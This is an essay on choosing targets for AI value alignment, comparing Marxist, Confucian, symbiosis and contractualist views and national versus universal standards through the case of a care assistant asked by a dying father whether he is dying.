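A list of values, such as China's twelve core socialist values, is easy to publish and debate. But Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, point out that nobody can list every use and output of a general-purpose model, so aligning it is never finished. Values on a list can also conflict. Role duties settle some of these conflicts, since a judge and a friend should weigh fairness and mercy differently, but somebody has to define the roles. The last option is for people and machines to adjust their aims to each other as they live together.

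### Which target each position supports

Marxists who argue from practice think machines cannot answer for what they do. This doesn't settle which of the five targets to choose, but it does mean that a person has to answer for the choice. They also fear that people's moral judgement will wither if they hand it over to AI. This suggests that people should keep the hard decisions, and that who chooses the target matters more than which one they choose. A Marxist would be especially wary of aligning AI with plain instructions, because these often come from whoever owns or rents the machine.

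Some authors come close to this conclusion themselves. Wang Shao, who teaches in the School of Marxism at Tongji University, argues in *The Alignment of AI Ethics Governance and AI Rule of Law* that ethics cannot settle value alignment without the rule of law. Wang recommends a minimal approach in which designers have some room for error, regulators combine ethics with law once a system is in use, and penalties are proportionate to the fault. *Subjectivity Masking and Uncovering of Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment* warns that alignment, though it can protect people's standing as subjects, can also crowd out their own feeling, thinking and activity. Its remedies include transparent algorithms and more participation in practice.

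Confucians who base morality on feeling, as Fu Changzhen did in 2019, rarely discuss alignment targets. But if morality grows from compassion and only people have compassion, AI should support people's efforts to become good and leave them occasions to practise. This conclusion is an inference from their view, and it constrains any target without settling which one to choose. For example, a busy son might prefer an assistant that phones his mother every Sunday in his voice. A system aligned with his preferences would make the call, and he would lose the habit of asking how she is. Bella Pei Wang herself draws a similar conclusion when she criticises chatbots that are always available as friends.

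Role ethics leads to role duties, and JeeLoo Liu makes this explicit by putting the robot's role first among her rules. Other Confucians mean roles between people. In a dialogue in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2017), the philosopher Yao Xinzhong asked Roger Ames, a leading defender of Confucian role ethics, whether people would still need traditional roles after technology had changed how they live. Ames replied that the parties to a relationship may change, as when people order food through WeChat, but people will still live in relationships. This does not show that the ordering program has a role of its own. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and addresses how systems that learn from rewards could acquire role obligations inspired by *ren*.

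Among the advocates of symbiosis, Xia rejects one-way alignment only for superintelligent machines that have formed their own values, and keeps it for today's systems. Sun and Wang want to replace one-way alignment with a balance between humans and AI as two subjects, although they accept that AI is so far only a quasi-subject. A care assistant with no aims of its own has nothing to adjust on its side, so their view implies little about how it should behave.

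### How norms differ between relationships

Anyone who chooses role duties as an alignment target needs an account of what each role requires. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) bases its account mainly on psychology. It gives the example of a lonely, depressed user who confides in a chatbot, which replies that it cannot discuss personal matters. This reply might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor but would look like a fault in a mental-health app.

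Their model describes relationships by four functions:

- *Care*: meeting someone's needs without expecting a particular benefit in return.
- *Transaction*: exchanging benefits and keeping track of who owes what.
- *Hierarchy*: coordinating people with unequal authority in a way that benefits both.
- *Mating*: forming and keeping sexual or romantic bonds.

In a given relationship, people expect some of these functions and reject others, to varying degrees. They expect parents to care for a small child and have authority over it, and strongly reject mating between them. Close friends care for each other but usually avoid tracking who owes what. In a sample of Americans, these expectations predicted moral judgements better than how closely related or socially close the two people were.

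Earp and colleagues think all societies need the four functions, but the detailed rules vary. Neighbours in a Chinese farming village may help one another without counting favours, while those in a city apartment block may expect repayment. The rules also vary between generations and change over time. Many patients used to accept that the doctor knew best, but many now expect to share in decisions.

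A person's relationship with an AI also involves a third party, the company that controls the AI. Earp and colleagues compare the company to parents who hire a nanny. The nanny looks after the child within limits that the parents set. But good parents also care about the child, whereas a company may profit from a user's dependence. The company can also change the relationship suddenly. When an update stopped the companion chatbot Replika from responding to sexual advances, some users were distressed.

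This is a good way to work out what people will expect of a machine, but it cannot show what the machine ought to do. Earp and colleagues say that their model describes norms without judging whether they are desirable. If people in a town expected daughters-in-law to obey without question, the model would include that expectation, and an engineer who used the model to set targets would reinforce it. Researchers would also have to measure norms outside the United States before anyone used the model to set targets elsewhere. Earp and colleagues also note that a Confucian might advise caution about relationships with AI, since a machine without real feeling or *ren* could disturb the relationships people already have.

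### Whether to tell a dying father

Suppose a 78-year-old widower with advanced cancer lives at home and his mind is clear. His daughter rents a care assistant, gives it his medical records and tells it never to say that he is dying. One night he asks it whether he is dying.

An alignment target of following instructions does not settle whether the assistant should obey whoever rents it and keep quiet, or obey the man it looks after and answer him. The daughter's order also does not require the assistant to say that he is getting better. It could obey her by declining to answer, though he would probably guess why.

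If the target is the father's preferences, the assistant first has to find out whether he wants the truth or reassurance. The good assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe does not presume to know, so it could ask how much he wants to hear. Some designers would instead follow the preferences he would have if he were better informed. This helps little here, because he may not want the information, and nobody can find out by giving it to him.

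If the assistant also counts the daughter's preferences, its choice depends on how it weights them against the dying man's. Suppose telling him satisfies his preferences by 4 units and frustrates hers by 6. With equal weights the total is −2, so the assistant stays silent. If his preferences count double, because it is his life, the total is 2 × 4 − 6 = 2 and it tells him. Many people would think that a dying man's wish to know about his own death should count for more than anyone else's wish to hide it, though Harsanyi argued for equal weights.

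A list that includes both integrity and harmony could support either answer. The law may also leave room for judgement, since China's Civil Code requires medical staff to explain a patient's condition to the patient, or to close relatives if telling the patient is impossible or inappropriate. By contrast, Yi and Xie (2023), two researchers at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, argue in *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* that AI must always be honest, because people who could not trust its answers would stop using it. On this view, the assistant must not tell the father that he is recovering, whoever set it up, but it may decline to answer.

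Yi and Xie also say that one user must not use AI to harm or dominate another. The daughter wants to protect her father. But if he would have used his last weeks to see his brother or change his will, she is also deciding how he spends them.

If the assistant follows role duties, its answer depends on which role it has. A nurse would probably find out what the patient wants to know and then answer honestly, or fetch a doctor. A private secretary to the daughter would keep her confidence. JeeLoo Liu's later rules would have the assistant learn from examples of good carers, but good carers in different hospitals may act differently. The daughter cannot settle the matter by comparing herself to a parent instructing a nanny, because she does not have the authority over a competent adult that parents have over a small child.

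Earp and colleagues suggest a better approach when they ask whether an AI caregiver should ever override a patient's wishes. Competent users could decide this in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. When the assistant arrived, the father could have said whether he wanted to hear bad news and, if not, whom he trusted to decide. His daughter could then keep the news from him with his permission, but the problem remains if nobody asked him.

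The answers from the other positions have to be inferred. A Marxist who wants people to keep the hard judgements would have the assistant call the doctor, and would ask why the company lets the paying relative control what a patient hears. Calling the doctor is sensible in the afternoon, but at three in the morning, "the doctor will speak to you tomorrow" may tell the patient everything. A Confucian who starts from feeling might have the assistant ring the daughter and encourage her to come, since the conversation belongs to her and her father, and a machine that handled it smoothly would take it away from her. She might still refuse to tell him. Symbiosis does not settle what to do that night. Xia's respect for differences would presumably extend to this family's ways, but the father and daughter disagree.

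### One target for the whole world

Gan Huaming and Peng Zeyu (2026) make the most direct Chinese case for a global target in *人工智能价值对齐的目标* ("The Goal of AI Value Alignment"). They reject users' instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and personal values as targets, along with the values of particular communities. They argue that AI should follow only what all humanity shares, which they reduce to one rule from game theory that they call "natural justice".

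Under this rule, an agent treats every similar dealing that involves any of the present parties as another round of one long game. It cooperates in the first round. After that:

1. If it broke the rule by mistake last time, it makes amends by cooperating, whatever the others did.
2. If nobody broke the rule last time, it cooperates.
3. If it kept the rule but somebody else broke it, it stops cooperating for this round.

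Cooperating means playing one's part in an arrangement that is stable, wastes nothing and gives everyone equal weighted gains. Gan and Peng find their rule of cooperation in Confucius, who said to repay kindness with kindness and injury with uprightness. They expect that people would choose the rule if they did not know their own place in society, and that it would win a worldwide vote. They have not tested these predictions with a vote or a survey.

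Gan and Peng's target is also less global than it sounds, because they say culture sets the weights in human societies. Two societies could follow the same rule and divide the gains differently. In the father's case, the rule does not settle whether cooperating means telling him or sparing him. The rule's punishment is also crude when several people are involved. If the daughter broke a promise, an assistant that stopped cooperating would harm her father too. Gan and Peng themselves ask whether AI would keep to the rule if it became so powerful that humans could no longer influence the outcome.

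Yi and Xie make a better case for universal rules. They adapt Kant's test to say that AI should act only on rules that people could want every AI system to follow, and they connect this with the Confucian idea of *shu*. To score a proposed rule, they take each AI system and task, multiply the probability that the rule would lead to disaster by the probability that it would violate most people's will, and add up the results. The rule passes if the total is close to zero.

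Multiplying the two probabilities makes the test too lenient. A rule that every assistant must answer in verse would annoy nearly everybody but cause no disaster, so it would score zero and pass. Requiring both to be low would solve this problem.

Universal rules have advantages. A migrant's AI assistant would keep the same standards in the new country, and no government could excuse a lie by calling it traditional. Yi and Xie also point out that one AI system may learn from another's output, so dishonesty that one country tolerates could spread to systems elsewhere.

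The main danger is that a powerful group's values will be mistaken for everyone's. Xia repeats the worry that alignment could entrench the outlook of white, middle-class Western men, and that a single machine ethic could give more power to whoever operates the machines. Yi and Xie's tests give this worry some support. They gave ten language models available in 2023 a standard questionnaire about moral values. The newer, aligned models strongly favoured care and fairness, and scored lower on loyalty, authority and sanctity than some models without alignment training. Yi and Xie note that these last three values vary more between cultures. The questionnaire was short, so the result is only suggestive. But a "universal" target that left out loyalty and respect for authority would omit much of what many Confucians care about.

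A global target also does not resolve disagreement within a culture, because the side whose view is rejected has it rejected everywhere. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any company or government able to build a system serving all humanity impartially would have an incentive to do so.

### One target for each country

In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Gardels argues against a universal alignment target because people don't share a single idea of a good life. He asked the Chinese AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee whether censorship would distort China's language models. Lee replied that every cultural zone censors something: criticism of the Party in China, offensive speech about race and gender in the West, and blasphemy against Muhammad in the Islamic world. Gardels concludes that each "great cultural space" will align its models to its own sensitivities.

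Separate national models would reduce one kind of hegemony. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told the New York Times that French and American values differ in subtle but important ways, and a French model could reflect the difference. But dividing models by country creates another hegemony inside each country, because the majority or the government then decides for everyone else. Gardels admits that his contrast between Western individualism and Chinese interdependence risks reducing each culture to an essence.

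The case of the dying father shows how large that risk is. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In 1979 a similar survey at another American hospital found that 97% preferred to tell them. An American alignment target set in 1961 would have looked like a fact about the culture, but most doctors would have rejected it within twenty years. Families in China now disagree about whether to tell patients, so a national target would favor one side.

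Migration makes it unclear which country's target applies. The father may have moved from Guangzhou to Toronto at sixty, while his daughter grew up in Canada. The assistant could go by local law, the patient's passport or the language he speaks, which might give different answers. If it guessed from his surname that he would not want to know, it would be stereotyping him. The choice of target can also be unclear for minorities who never moved. A Tibetan Buddhist in Chengdu might want to know he is dying so that he can prepare for death with a monk.

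The arrangement works worst when governments define "culture". Lee is right that social pressure shapes Western models too, but a company can ignore that pressure, or a rival can publish what it leaves out, whereas a company in China cannot opt out of the core socialist values. The Chinese Values Corpus, which builds on that official list, shows how easily a state's position can be treated as data about what a people believes, even though someone who opposes the government may belong to that people as much as the officials who wrote the list.

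### A shared minimum with local role norms

The third arrangement sets a few rules for every system and lets norms for particular roles vary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support something similar, with many AI systems following different standards that the people affected negotiate for each use. They argue that disagreement does little harm when a system hardly affects outsiders, because each group can run its own system. By that reasoning, the shared rules should forbid helping with cyberattacks but let each group decide how a system should address a grandmother.

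People can't negotiate every time an assistant has to answer a question, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that systems use methods that take less time and effort to approximate what the parties would agree to. Because the target is an agreement, no party may impose its view. At three in the morning, for example, the assistant could use a simple rule that fathers and daughters would probably both accept if neither knew who would fall ill first.

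Local norms should then be starting points that a person can change. In *"人机对齐问题"对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* ("The Philosophical Challenge the 'Human-Machine Alignment Problem' Poses to DeepSeek"), Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, argues that AI should protect the harmless "prejudgements" that make cultures different and screen out harmful biases. He defines a bias as a prejudgement that an agent keeps even when it meets a striking counterexample. An assistant in Guangzhou might begin by assuming that patients want their families to hear bad news first. If a patient says that he wants to hear it himself and the assistant still defers to his daughter, its assumption has become a bias.

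Xu thinks large language models such as DeepSeek cannot find this balance because they rest on behaviourist assumptions. But the father's case does not seem to need a new kind of AI, since an assistant could ask him what he wants and remember the answer. A different weakness in Xu's definition is that it covers how an agent handles information but not what it believes. An assistant could readily revise its assumptions and still start with cruel ones, so the shared minimum has to exclude those separately.

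This arrangement handles disagreement and migration better than the other two. The father's assistant could start from the customs of Guangzhou or Toronto and change when he corrected it. A minority family would not need its own national model. But the assistant would still have to ask in a language the family spoke well, and the patient would have to feel able to answer frankly, because some people will say what they think their children want to hear.

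The minimum is itself open to the charge of hegemony, because somebody has to write it. Suppose it says that an assistant must not lie to a competent adult about his own health on someone else's orders. Fan Ruiping, who co-wrote *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, wrote in 1997 that East Asian medical ethics gives the right to decide to the family, and Western medical ethics gives it to the patient. Someone who accepts the East Asian principle could object that the minimum takes the Western side. Yi and Xie's argument is a partial answer, since they defend honesty both as the Confucian virtue *xin* and by Kant's test. But a Confucian who values *xin* may still make an exception for a kind lie within a family.

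The best defence of the rule is that it protects the father, who has the most to lose, and still leaves him free to choose the family's way and let his daughter decide. If a rule gave her the decision from the start, he could not opt out, because he would not know there was anything to object to. This defence relies on the value of individual choice, so it will not persuade everyone. *Value Alignment*, a paper by a philosopher in Hong Kong, criticises the wider discussion for relying too heavily on consensus, which may not be possible here.

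Governments are the hardest problem for this arrangement too. A state could refuse to license an assistant that follows the minimum, or could declare that every citizen's role includes loyalty to the ruling party. Companies could decline to sell there, but few would give up a large market. Openness would help a little. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* recommends making the value choices in tests of AI systems explicit instead of assuming that everyone agrees, and Earp and colleagues suggest that regulators require companies to state publicly what role each system has. For the care assistant, that statement should include who can restrict what it says. If the father heard on the first day that his daughter had this power, he could object before there was any bad news to hide.
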